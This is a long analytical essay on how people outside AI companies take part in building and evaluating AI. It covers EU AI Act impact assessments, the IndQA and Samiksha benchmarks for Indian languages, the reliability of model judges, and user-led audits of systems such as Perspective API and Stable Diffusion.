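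*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) is about people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one. These "secondary stakeholders" include people whose posts or code become training data. Ajmani and colleagues count people whom a system clearly and directly affects, such as parents in child-welfare cases, as primary stakeholders, even if they have no account. A rejected job applicant would presumably be primary too, even though the developer might treat the applicant as remote.

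One study drew on interviews with twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers. A volunteer moderator knew that companies were training language models on her community's posts, but could only accept this or leave the community. A paid content moderator had not realised that her work was training AI. She had agreed to a job that the company called slightly challenging, and ended up watching gruesome videos of the war in her home country. By contrast, a mental-health specialist who labelled therapy sessions for an AI company could refuse a distressing one and receive another. Twelve interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but the specialist's experience suggests that companies can offer people a real choice when they want to.

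Ajmani and colleagues argue that people must know they are taking part before they can consent, and must consent before they can have meaningful influence. Much of the work that goes into AI is done by people who don't know they are taking part.

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants and interviewed five researchers. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system or people who created and labelled data, usually through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. Approaching strangers worked less well. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits, but no collaborations resulted.

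Working through an organisation can help because it may already have the trust of a community that remembers bad treatment by the researchers' university, and it can handle some of the practical arrangements. But an organisation reaches the people it already knows. Birhane and colleagues expect invitations to miss the very worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no time to look for opportunities or don't belong to the right networks. The UTOPIA project similarly missed the typists.

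Teams also leave people out because including them would take too much time or money. One of Kim's interviewees left out a group because including it could have added years to the study, partly because of ethics approval. The interviewee later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. In *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), a workshop participant said that monthly meetings with community members were possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. The twenty people at those workshops were nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates, so it was largely professionals who discussed how to share power with communities.

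Better recruitment would help teams that are already trying to involve people outside the company. It would do less for the 36 survey respondents who expected to affect non-users but involved none, because many of their employers had little commercial reason to look for non-users.

### What EU law requires

Regulation could give development teams a reason to involve people outside the company. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on developers of "high-risk" AI systems and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Under Article 27, some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to systems used in critical infrastructure, such as water supplies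 or road traffic.

The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it might harm them, how humans will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong. The deployer must also notify the authority that supervises the market. None of these requirements obliges the deployer to speak to anyone in the affected groups.

Recital 96 of the Act says that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil-society organisations when they gather information for the assessment. The recital is part of the Act's explanatory preamble and does not create duties of its own. A welfare office could therefore lawfully invite claimants to help identify the risks, or have its staff write the whole assessment without consulting anyone outside the office. A private manufacturer that uses AI to screen job applicants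 would not normally have to do this assessment.

Deployers will have to inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk AI system at work, and tell people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a 2024 guide from the law firm Taylor Wessing. Informing people is a low rung on Arnstein's ladder, and Norway's 1977 law already required more.

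Organisations also have longer to prepare. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the duties for these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. Legislators explained in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were behind schedule. ECNL objected in *AI Omnibus* that the delay postpones much-needed protection and that providers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market in the meantime. The amendments also give deployers more leeway over the Article 27 assessments, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

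By the time a deployer carries out the assessment, a developer has usually decided what the system is for and built it. Kallina and colleagues propose an earlier assessment, in which developers would have to report how they agreed on the system's purpose with affected communities.

Their survey gives stronger evidence that regulation brings in lawyers and risk assessors than that it brings in the people a system affects. In regulated industries, 59% of respondents had involved their company's legal or compliance team, compared with 29% elsewhere, and 17% had brought in outside risk assessors, compared with 2%. Respondents in regulated industries were also more likely to have involved affected non-users (17% compared with 5%), but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

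## Two benchmarks for India, one by experts and one with communities

The assessments in the EU's AI Act concern systems that an organisation is about to use. Benchmarks matter earlier, when developers are comparing models and deciding what to improve, and the people who build them can largely choose who helps. Two benchmarks that appeared in India in 2025 involved very different groups. OpenAI built IndQA with 261 experts, including journalists, scholars and artists. Three other organisations built Samiksha by interviewing civil-society organisations and paying ordinary speakers of Indian languages to write and grade.

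Both projects began from the complaint that many tests in languages other than English are translations of English tests or consist of multiple-choice questions, so they miss much of what people in a particular place need to know. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) also mentions a commercial interest, since India is ChatGPT's second-largest market and about a billion people there do not use English as their primary language.

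### How OpenAI built IndQA

IndQA has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten areas, from food and religion to law and sport. Experts wrote difficult questions about their own regions and specialities, in languages they speak at a native level. The experts included a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster who coaches leading players and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha.

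For each question, experts also wrote an ideal answer, an English translation and a rubric, much as physicians had done for HealthBench. Each criterion in the rubric is worth points according to its importance. A model judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) checks which criteria a reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

In an invented example, a question in Kannada asks what a host will offer a guest on the morning of Ugadi, the new year festival, and why. The expert gives 3 points for naming neem and jaggery, 5 for explaining that the bitter and the sweet stand for the sorrows and joys of the coming year, 2 for saying that the guest should eat them together, and 2 for not confusing Ugadi with a harvest festival. A reply that meets every criterion except the explanation gets 7 points out of 12, or 58%. With equal weights, it would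 score 75%. The weights reflect the expert's opinion that a reply that names the ingredients without explaining their meaning has missed the main point.

The model judge still has to determine whether a Kannada sentence contains the explanation, although it does not choose the weights. OpenAI's announcement does not report how often the judge agreed with the experts.

### Filtering out the questions OpenAI's models could answer

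OpenAI tested each question on its strongest models at the time: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This stops a benchmark from being too easy at release but also distorts comparisons between companies.

Suppose two companies' models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and one company keeps only the 50 that its own model got wrong. Its model now scores zero. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the rival's model answers about 25 of the remaining 50 correctly and scores about 50%, although the models are equally good. OpenAI's filter was milder, because it used several models and the rubrics allow partial marks. But it biased scores in the same direction, and OpenAI acknowledges that it could put all its models at a disadvantage.

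At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5 scored 34.9%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3% and xAI's Grok 4 28.5%, according to the Indian exam-preparation site Adda247. A lead of 0.6 points means little, and the filter may have hidden a larger one. OpenAI picked the questions for their difficulty, so GPT-5's score doesn't measure how often it fails when people in India ask it something.

OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track progress within a family of models. The filter also affects this use, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o will have failed some of the questions through bad luck, and a later model could do better on them without knowing more. This probably explains only part of the improvement, since GPT-4 Turbo, an older model that OpenAI did not use in the filter, scored just 12.1%.

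The filter also limited the experts' influence, because OpenAI would discard a question that most of its models could already answer, even if an expert thought it was the most important one in the field.

### Samiksha's health pilot

Karya, one of Samiksha's three founders, pays people across India, many in rural or low-income areas, for digital tasks such as recording speech. The Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to have more say over AI, helped design the study, and Microsoft Research India advised on methods. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which ran from June to August 2025 and covered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

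The team first interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations that work closely with local communities. Four of the five already had a chatbot. The team asked what people wanted to know about their health and what made a chatbot's reply good or bad, then grouped the answers into eight broad topics, such as maternal health, chronic illness and care for older relatives.

Next, Karya recruited 15 data workers, five for each language. Each wrote about 50 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, for a total of 810 queries. The workers also "localised" 260 English queries from the logs of a real chatbot, translating them into the three languages and adding cultural context where it helped. This produced another 780 queries.

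The queries that workers wrote themselves often mix medicine with family life and hearsay. In one, translated from Kannada, someone with dengue asks, "some people say eating papaya leaves will help, is this true or false?" In another, someone begins "I have diabetes but I don't feel like taking medication" and asks how to control the disease without it. In a Hindi query, someone asks what to do when older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed at once but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

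Karya's coordinators and the team's sample questions also influenced the workers' queries. The coordinators reviewed the queries and asked for changes. After seeing a sample about snake bites, several workers wrote about rat bites. A sample about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit led to a query about pregnant women avoiding papaya.

In the last phase, three models answered about half of the queries. Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had written queries, rated the replies. They answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four criteria: whether a reply was clear and fluent, helpful and relevant, accurate as far as they could tell, and complete without being wordy. They recorded a voice note to explain each rating. They also picked the better reply in each of a set of pairs, without guidance from the team on what "better" meant.

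### Community raters and model judges

People cannot grade tens of thousands of replies quickly or cheaply, so the team also tested whether models could do it. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, graded the same replies as the workers.

The two model judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other, but only about 0.13 with the workers' scores. At 0.13, one set of scores accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. A developer who used only the two models might have been reassured by their moderate agreement and missed how weakly their scores were related to the workers'.

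The model judges gave nearly everything high marks. The workers gave lower and more varied marks, and were harder on missing information and awkward language. The judges' and workers' average scores put the three models in roughly the same order, so a model judge may be good enough for a rough ranking. But three models can be ordered in only six ways, and in the paired comparisons the judges disagreed about which of the top two was better. A rough ranking is also of little use in deciding whether a particular reply is safe to send to a patient.

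There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.13 correlation. When most of a judge's marks are close to the maximum, there is little variation to correlate with anything. Hamna and colleagues also don't report how closely the workers agreed, and two neighbours might well disagree about the same reply.

More importantly, the workers judged accuracy by general impression, and the team had no medical answer key. If a worker accepts a claim about papaya leaves and a model judge rejects it, the correlation falls, but that doesn't show who was right. Hamna and colleagues say people caught subtle factual errors that the models missed. That may be true, but the team could not establish it without doctors, and laypeople elsewhere have rated chatbots favourably where physicians saw clear differences.

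So the pilot is good evidence that these two models' opinions could not substitute for these workers' opinions, but it does not show whose opinion was medically sound.

The result does not transfer directly to IndQA, either, because checking whether a reply mentions neem and jaggery is easier for a model than deciding whether it is "helpful". It makes sense to measure the agreement between model judges and people in each case. A presentation at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, advised researchers to use model judges sparingly and only after comparing them with people.

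Researchers sometimes have a good reason to use a model instead of a person. In *Pariksha* (2024), an earlier evaluation, Karya's workers made 90,000 judgements in ten Indian languages. The researchers used only model judges for its preliminary safety test because they had ethical concerns about involving the workers.

### Who spoke for the users?

Hamna and colleagues describe Samiksha as "co-created" with civil-society organisations and community members. The organisations had a smaller part in the pilot than this suggests. They gave unpaid interviews, which the researchers condensed into topics and four criteria.

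The pilot did not reflect some of the organisations' advice. Organisations stressed that a chatbot should ask questions before it answers, because people rarely give full information at first, as the Oxford researchers also saw in their transcripts. The pilot gave each model a single query and graded a single reply, and none of the four criteria covered follow-up questions. One organisation had found that community health workers preferred short replies while patients and carers preferred longer, more reassuring ones, a difference that a single criterion for completeness and conciseness can't show. Another organisation said its own chatbot had never caught on because health workers would rather ask a colleague or search Google, and a ranking of chatbots can't show that the intended users don't want one.

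The organisations also disagreed. One saw value in a reassuring answer, even a slightly misleading one, if the chatbot also directed the person to a nearby clinic. Another wanted complete and accurate answers with references. The researchers settled such questions.

Organisations are useful intermediaries because they know far more patients than a research team could interview in three months and can explain people's worries in terms that developers can act on. But each organisation mainly sees the problems it was set up to deal with. Many representatives recognised this and told the researchers, "We cannot speak on behalf of users".

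The data workers were meant to supply what the organisations could not. They were closer to ordinary users but still an unusual group. All 15 were between 19 and 36, 14 had studied beyond high school, and all had done data work for Karya before. A 70-year-old farmer with diabetes might ask different questions. Karya paid 10 rupees for each query and 20 for each evaluation, so the writing and localising came to roughly 1,000 rupees per person. Whether that was fair depends on how long each query took. Karya says it pays well above India's minimum wage.

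The five decisions in an evaluation were divided as follows:

| Decision | IndQA | Samiksha's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | OpenAI chose the areas and filtered the questions that experts wrote | Researchers chose health and set the topics after interviews; workers wrote the questions |
| Criteria | Experts wrote them for each question | Researchers drew up four after the interviews |
| Gathering evidence | OpenAI ran the models | Researchers ran the models |
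| Judging it | A model judge applied the experts' rubrics | Workers and two model judges |
| What follows | OpenAI decides for its own models | Developers decide, and need not act |

The organisations were on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. The workers had a little more power, because they decided what to ask within the topics and applied their own standards in the paired comparisons. The people who labelled images for ImageNet could do neither, so the workers count as co-creators in a narrow sense.

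IndQA's experts were also co-creators. They decided what a good answer to each question had to contain, so they had more control over the criteria than anyone outside the research team had in Samiksha, the community benchmark. But experts such as a film star and a grandmaster are not typical chatbot users, and OpenAI did not ask ordinary users to judge the quality of the answers.

Neither project gave most of its contributors public credit. OpenAI's announcement describes some of the experts without naming them. The pilot's paper refers to the organisations by number and lists only the researchers as authors. Karya did credit contributors by name for a book of indigenous recipes, and paid them, according to its *End of The Year 2025* (2025).

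### The enlarged evaluation

*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, reports on a much larger version from early 2026, with 23,785 queries in 11 languages on health, law, education and finance. People graded 14 models, and four AI models acting as judges graded 17.

In the pilot, workers found it hard to judge whether medical claims were correct. The researchers therefore replaced that question with one asking whether they would trust the answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to look at it. This is fairer to people without medical training, though people can trust a confident reply that is wrong.

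They also added a criterion for understanding local context, and the workers' scores differed more between models on this than on any other criterion. Some replies to Bengali questions assumed that the person lived in Bangladesh. One reply to a question about paying an electricity bill online listed Bangladeshi payment services, which would be no help in Kolkata. The model judges, by contrast, gave local relevance an average of 2.72 out of 3. Bhat and colleagues admit that the judges could not be expected to assess it properly, because they were given only the question and the answer.

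Overall, people's rankings of the models and the judges' rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.27. Ignoring ties, this means that people and judges put about 64% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The pilot's 0.13 compared scores for individual replies, so the higher figure here does not show an improvement.

The sharpest disagreement was over GPT-5:

| Who judged | Scoring one reply at a time | Choosing between two replies |
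|---|---|---|
| People | Last of 14 models | Second of 14 |
| Model judges | First of 17 | First of 14 |

Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and present it mainly as a disagreement between people and machines. But people who compared replies in pairs liked GPT-5 nearly as much as the judges did, so how people were asked must also matter. The scoring rule may be partly responsible. For content and for language, a reply lost one point for a single problem and two for two or more, however minor. GPT-5's replies tended to be wordy and full of jargon. A rater might mark two such faults and still prefer the reply to a shorter one that left out something important.

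The method also affected how good the models looked overall. People gave single replies a high average score, 2.57 out of 3, but when they saw two replies side by side, they called both bad 23.8% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time. Newer models have come out since, but anyone who tests them will have to choose between the same two methods.

The researchers then tried to make the judges rate more like people by showing two of them examples of the workers' ratings. This worked well for Sarvam-M, whose ranking of the models moved much closer to people's and put GPT-5 sixth instead of first. But the method depends on people doing the rating first. The researchers also used only examples on which two raters had fully agreed, so the judges were not shown where the workers differed.

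### Did anyone gain more say?

After the pilot, the team planned to pay the organisations, consult them regularly and let them review the topics and rubrics before the data work began. But in the larger evaluation it interviewed 14 organisations, again without paying them, and again turned the interviews into topics and rubrics itself.

The main addition was three online workshops, on health, education and finance, with 11 experts from six organisations. They produced some of the project's most useful criticism. A participant from Nagaland, in the far north-east, said the models kept recommending technology courses, while many young people there hoped to move to a bigger city and train in beauty and spa work. Finance experts objected that replies assumed people could use a formal bank, when most in their communities relied on informal borrowing. Health experts warned against offering yoga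 or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, since a frightened person might choose the remedy and put off the visit.

However, the experts rated replies against criteria the researchers had already set, and mostly read them in English. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that this hid language problems. No workshop covered law, the domain in which workers were least likely to trust replies that were well written and complete.

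The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* argues that a small group of institutions should not have the power to define good performance, but it also says of the grading criteria, "We defined several criteria". The three founders listened before defining them, which is more than many benchmark builders do, but they made the decision themselves. It is fair to call Samiksha community-informed, with community members as paid judges. "Co-created" describes the writing of the queries much better than the writing of the rubrics.

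### Participation and scale

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that some of these limits are hard to avoid. A foundation model is a large, general model, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many purposes. Suresh and colleagues reviewed how the public has contributed to such models, including by ranking pairs of answers, voting on rules for a chatbot and searching for harmful behaviour. Most of these methods let people state preferences or discuss options that the developers had chosen.

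They call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. First, the companies that control the models have little incentive to share decisions. Second, people contribute best when discussing a setting they know, whereas a foundation model is meant to work everywhere. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring program in her own classroom, but much less about whether an AI model should put respect above clarity.

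The first cause applies less to evaluation than to building a model. Karya and its partners did not need OpenAI's agreement to have people in India grade GPT-5, and they published a result in which it came last. They do have some ties to the industry, since Microsoft sells access to GPT-5 and Karya lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its partners. Outsiders can test a model but have no power to change it, so they depend on the developer to act on what they find. Suresh and colleagues also point out that helping to evaluate a model does not guarantee that products built on it won't harm others in the same community.

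The second cause is harder to avoid, because even India alone is a very broad setting. *Common to Whom?* (2026) presents a benchmark for measuring how everyday cultural knowledge varies between India's regions. An answer that suits a family in Kerala may be wrong in Punjab, and a national average would hide this.

Samiksha's growth shows that paid tasks are easier to expand than discussions. Native speakers still wrote the queries in each language instead of translating one set into the other ten, a considerable achievement with more than 20,000 queries. The discussions did not grow at the same rate. The pilot had about 320 queries for each organisation it interviewed, and the enlarged version had about 1,700. People also graded a smaller share of the replies. Fourteen models answering every query would produce about 333,000 replies, of which people scored roughly 32,000 one at a time, while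 the model judges scored nearly all of them. Paid tasks are easy to multiply because each one is short and separate, but agreeing on what a good answer looks like takes conversation, which becomes longer and harder when the number of languages doubles.

Suresh and colleagues suggest working at three levels. The bottom level is the foundation model. The middle level is a "subfloor", where patient groups, unions or charities share data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care. The top level is the "surface", a particular tool in a particular place, where the people affected can help decide how it should work and whether they want it at all. For example, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents to test software that transcribes medical appointments, and each hospital's patients and staff could then decide whether to allow it in the consulting room. The proposal is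 untested, and its case studies are hypothetical.

Samiksha's health questions would be a reasonable start on a shared base of test questions for India. A clinic in Kerala could take the Malayalam ones, add questions its own patients ask, and let the patients set the criteria. The patients would then be discussing a tool they might use.

But the clinic would need the questions to do this, and if developers train their models on the test items, the scores stop meaning much. The presentation at NeurIPS advised against releasing a benchmark whose results will inform important decisions. Secrecy would protect the comparison between companies, but it would keep the benchmark from the organisations and workers who supplied the material and might want to use it themselves. There is also no obvious standard to use instead. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation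 Models* (2026), a survey from August, had to score Indian languages separately from other subjects because it found no global benchmark for them.

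## Tools that let users audit generative AI

A benchmark finds only the failures that its questions test for, but people who use a system every day come across others by accident. Twitter users noticed that when a photo contained a white face and a Black face, the site's automatic cropping tended to keep the white one in the preview. They posted test images, checked one another's results and exposed a pattern that the company had missed, although it said it had tested the feature for bias.

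In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues collected 15 cases of users finding harmful behaviour in algorithmic systems. They argue that developers miss such harms because some appear only in particular places or when people use a system in unexpected ways, and because developers may lack the background to recognise them. One team spent months checking an image-captioning system for gender and racial bias, then learned after launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The cases came from news, social media and the researchers' own knowledge, so they show that users can find serious problems but not how often users do so. Several of the users were experts, including a professor who found her name linked to an arrest record in a Google search.

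*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that lets people without technical training audit Perspective API, which publishers use to score how toxic a comment is. Like the health systems that patients and parents have audited in Scotland, Perspective API makes a prediction about each case. A user rates about 20 comments, and a model predicts how that person would rate thousands more. The user can then see where Perspective API's scores differ from these predicted ratings, pick out examples and write a report. An audit takes about half an hour, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022).

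Seventeen people used one such tool to audit Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. They found problems that experts had already reported and others that experts had largely overlooked. For example, the API missed veiled hate but flagged slurs that minorities had reclaimed. However, most of the opinions attributed to users in such an audit are a model's guesses, so users need to check the examples before they make a claim.

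### From a suspicious picture to a report

Generative AI is harder to audit because people can ask it for almost anything, so there is no fixed set of outputs to check. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website for auditing models that make pictures from written prompts. The researchers first watched 11 people, aged 18 to 80, look for harmful pictures from the model Stable Diffusion, and interviewed seven people who work on AI products in industry.

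All 11 users struggled to explain what was wrong with a picture, even when they sensed a problem. One compared pictures of "rich people" and "poor people" and noticed that the poor people all dressed in the same style, but was unsure how to explain why this mattered. The practitioners wanted to know what a user had seen, why it might be harmful and to whom.

In the later user study of the finished tool, WeAudit, a student from Pakistan asked for pictures of "Pakistani people" and at first saw nothing wrong. WeAudit can display the results of two prompts side by side, and when the student added "Indian people", the pictures of Pakistanis were of much lower quality than those of Indians. Users can also return to their earlier prompts, browse examples from expert audits, or see which groups and harms other users have examined least.

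The student then filled in WeAudit's report form, where users describe what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and how the pictures would look with the problem fixed. Practitioners may not adopt the suggested fix, but it often clarifies what the user objected to. Users can also tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity or people they know. The student wrote that the difference would be "unfair for people like me who come from Pakistan".

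WeAudit posts each report on a forum, where others can add evidence or disagree. Under a report comparing an "angry person" with "angry women", one student pointed out that the men and women had very similar expressions. In the last step, verification, other people say whether the report is clear and whether they understand why its author sees harm.

### What 45 students found

In the main user study, 45 students at an American university audited Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and could then use the forum for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared two prompts. Seventeen students posted a total of 62 comments. The researchers also paid 84 people on Prolific to check the reports, and on average about 80% of checkers understood why a report's author saw harm.

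The students focused mostly on race and gender, which made up 69% of the 205 labels they used for affected groups. Those who viewed more of the expert examples reported more problems per prompt, but often by submitting close variations on the examples. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group working without WeAudit, so they can't say how much the tool added. They chose students to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version, so it remains unclear how well the tool would work for the people who most need it.

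Ten practitioners, three of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews, then reviewed the reports. They valued the explanations of who might be harmed and why. Comments in which other users expressed surprise gave them a sense of how the public might react, which helped them decide what to fix first. One practitioner said the tick boxes would make a report more credible without requiring the company to collect sensitive personal data.

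Dozens of the other reports were hard to interpret, perhaps because the form did not ask what the picture was for. A stereotyped picture of a nurse might do little damage in a private chat but a lot in a recruitment brochure. Some practitioners wanted users to rate how severe each harm was, and expected to need new tools to make sense of large numbers of written answers.

None of this shows that the reports would change a product, because the practitioners were reviewing audits done outside their own work and describing what they might do with them.

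### Too vague, unrepresentative or late?

Companies have had trouble using what users tell them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 12 practitioners at nine companies who had tried to involve users in audits. Some had received reports with too little detail to act on, and all had difficulty recruiting the right people. One American company struggled to find users in Japan and Korea who could judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries were offensive.

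All 12 also said managers and colleagues wanted numbers. When developers asked one practitioner what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad, the practitioner could offer only "a complex story". A product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive".

Vagueness is the easiest of these problems to fix. A structured form helps, and a better one would ask how the user meant to use the output. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a tool that collects people's ordinary conversations with language models, along with what they were trying to do and whether they thought it worked. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, 110 laypeople assessed 13 government systems that used algorithms, and they applied their ideas of fairness consistently while adjusting to the details of each case. But they did not always prioritise the biases they had noticed, so a developer might still not know what to fix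 first.

Users can find problems in an audit even if, as critics complain, they are unrepresentative. A single student can show that a model sometimes produces worse pictures of Pakistanis. Managers also want to know how often this happens, which even forty-five students can't show, but the developer can measure it by running the same two prompts a thousand times.

Who takes part still matters, because harms to a group may go unnoticed if nobody from that group is looking. Majority votes can make this worse. If only members of a certain group recognise a harm, and they make up 2% of the people who check reports, a random panel of ten checkers will include none of them about 82% of the time. In the WeAudit study, the researchers all understood a few reports that most checkers did not, possibly because the researchers came from groups that were rare among the checkers. A practitioner in the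 earlier interviews said that a team should often care most about the one person who contradicts everyone else.

Whether reports arrive too late depends mainly on the company. Twitter's users could test the cropping only after launch, but another practitioner had built a website where users could try an unreleased chatbot. Even then, as one practitioner pointed out, developers who lead an audit look for mistakes in the product, while users may think the product shouldn't exist.

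### Who decides, and who gets paid

With both IndieLabel and WeAudit, the company that owns the model decides which reports lead to changes, an imbalance that Deng and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier interviews, one practitioner said that the company's response depended on users' "yelling power": if researchers from a major institute and a single user from a community college both complained, the business team would put the researchers first. Giving priority to surprising reports has a similar drawback, since it favours harms that would embarrass the company over those that only a small group would notice.

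Users can put pressure on a company by making their findings public. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that some user audits have led major companies to change or drop an algorithm, or prompted lawmakers to propose new policies. Companies know this risk. One practitioner thought user reports would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". A private channel may get a problem fixed sooner, but users who agree to keep quiet have little recourse if the company ignores them.

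Deciding how to pay users is difficult because much of their work doesn't appear in the reports they submit. The WeAudit students tried about five sets of prompts for every report, and some students who submitted few reports wrote ones that practitioners found especially valuable. Paying per report would therefore be unfair, but practitioners also worried about paying people who only pretended to explore.

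One model is the bug bounty, in which a software company rewards outsiders who report security flaws. Twitter adapted it in 2021 with a competition to find biases in its cropping algorithm. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) suggests that such bounties could give users an established way to report bias. But a bounty pays nothing for an unsuccessful search, so it suits people with time to spare better than people with two jobs. Hourly pay with a bonus for neglected topics, an incentive that one practitioner proposed, would probably be fairer.

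### An AI assistant for the auditors

AI could take over some of this work. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a study from September, had 71 students audit a shopping chatbot for failures such as unsafe advice, invented product details and ignoring a customer's budget. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with an AI assistant, and about half had the assistant first. The researchers divided the work as follows:

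| Task | AI assistant | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Suggested messages to send | Used, edited or ignored them |
| Reading the chatbot's replies | No role | Decided whether to continue |
| Judging the replies | Flagged possible failures and their severity | Confirmed or dismissed the flags |
| Writing the report | Wrote a draft | Edited and submitted it |
| Combining the reports | Grouped them by type | Company practitioners decide which matter |

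With the assistant, the average share of a student's messages that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, although 35 of the 71 students found no failures in either round. Students also tested more widely, averaging 3.3 kinds of test instead of 2.5 and 3.1 product categories instead of 2.5. The number of failure types each student examined barely changed.

As a group, the students covered every kind of test and every type of failure with or without the assistant, so it gave individuals more ideas without widening the group's coverage. Twenty-four students said it suggested tests they might not have imagined, but six felt it had narrowed their thinking. One of the six began to write "prompts that followed a similar style". If thousands of people used the same assistant, they might all run similar tests, which would remove much of the benefit of having so many testers.

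The assistant had more influence on students' judgements. It flagged a possible failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 96% of those the students chose the same type of failure as the assistant. They submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unchanged. Reports were three times as long with the assistant, but one student admitted spending little time thinking about them.

This also casts some doubt on the higher success rate, because the students decided whether a test had succeeded. The assistant may have helped them find more failures, or it may have made them readier to call something a failure. They counted only 51 exchanges as successes, so they did not accept everything it flagged. Yet they rated 133 as high or critical severity, which suggests that some left the assistant's ratings in place without much thought. Independent experts could settle the question by judging the reports without knowing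 which had involved the assistant.

Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to be able to repeat a successful test after fixing the problem. They also wanted to check the assistant itself, for instance to see whether its suggestions were up to date or becoming repetitive. Like the model judges that graded answers in India, an auditing assistant needs its own evaluation. If a later audit finds fewer failures, the chatbot may have improved or the assistant may have become worse at spotting them.

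### Teachers in Hawaiʻi design their own audit

In all these studies, researchers designed the tool and users worked within it. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) instead asked teachers what an auditing tool should do. They held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, and gave each a $40 gift card. Fifteen of the educators already used AI in their teaching. Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture.

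Researchers showed teachers in Hawaiʻi real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples. Many teachers found the puzzle offensive because pineapple plantations were part of Hawaiʻi's colonisation, and would have preferred a crop such as taro. Some teachers in one workshop saw no bias in it. Many teachers in Hawaiʻi have recently moved from the mainland, so local users may lack local knowledge.

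The teachers' concerns fell into five groups: factual errors, shallow references to Hawaiian culture, Western versions of history, pictures that left out the islands' ethnic diversity, and treating Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. One teacher had used ChatGPT to organize traditional stories, or moʻolelo, for the school year. ChatGPT confused the story of how Māui found the islands with the one in which he catches the sun, and an outsider might have found the result plausible.

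They proposed three kinds of tool: one to trace the sources behind an answer, one to show whose perspectives it included or left out, and one to flag problems, partly so that pupils could learn to spot them.

The first differs most from an ordinary fact-check. A proverb or moʻolelo can have several legitimate interpretations, so a link to a source is not enough. Teachers wanted to know who had written the source and who had taught that person. As one put it, "who's your teacher?" A general-purpose audit might mark an answer correct because it matched a published text, but these teachers would still want to know whether to trust the text's author.

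Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas into a design for a browser extension, but did not build it. Tracing an AI answer to its sources is still technically difficult, and some of the relevant knowledge isn't online. The teachers also disagreed about who should run such a tool. Those in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to let each school decide. Some teachers feared that outsiders would misuse Hawaiian teaching materials, so the design keeps the sources and reports on local computers and shares them only within a trusted community.

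The researchers kept much of the control. All three of their examples concerned Hawaiian culture, and their analysis concentrated on it, although teachers also raised cheating and job losses. Pupils and community elders did not take part. But the workshops with teachers convinced the researchers that the general-purpose auditing tool they had planned would misrepresent local knowledge, so they dropped it. This makes the teachers co-creators of the design, though not of a working audit.

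The teachers wanted help deciding whether a lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use AI at all. Few were interested in reporting problems to AI companies. A teacher can act immediately on an audit that helps with such classroom decisions, without a company's permission, but the audit won't change the model's answers for other users.

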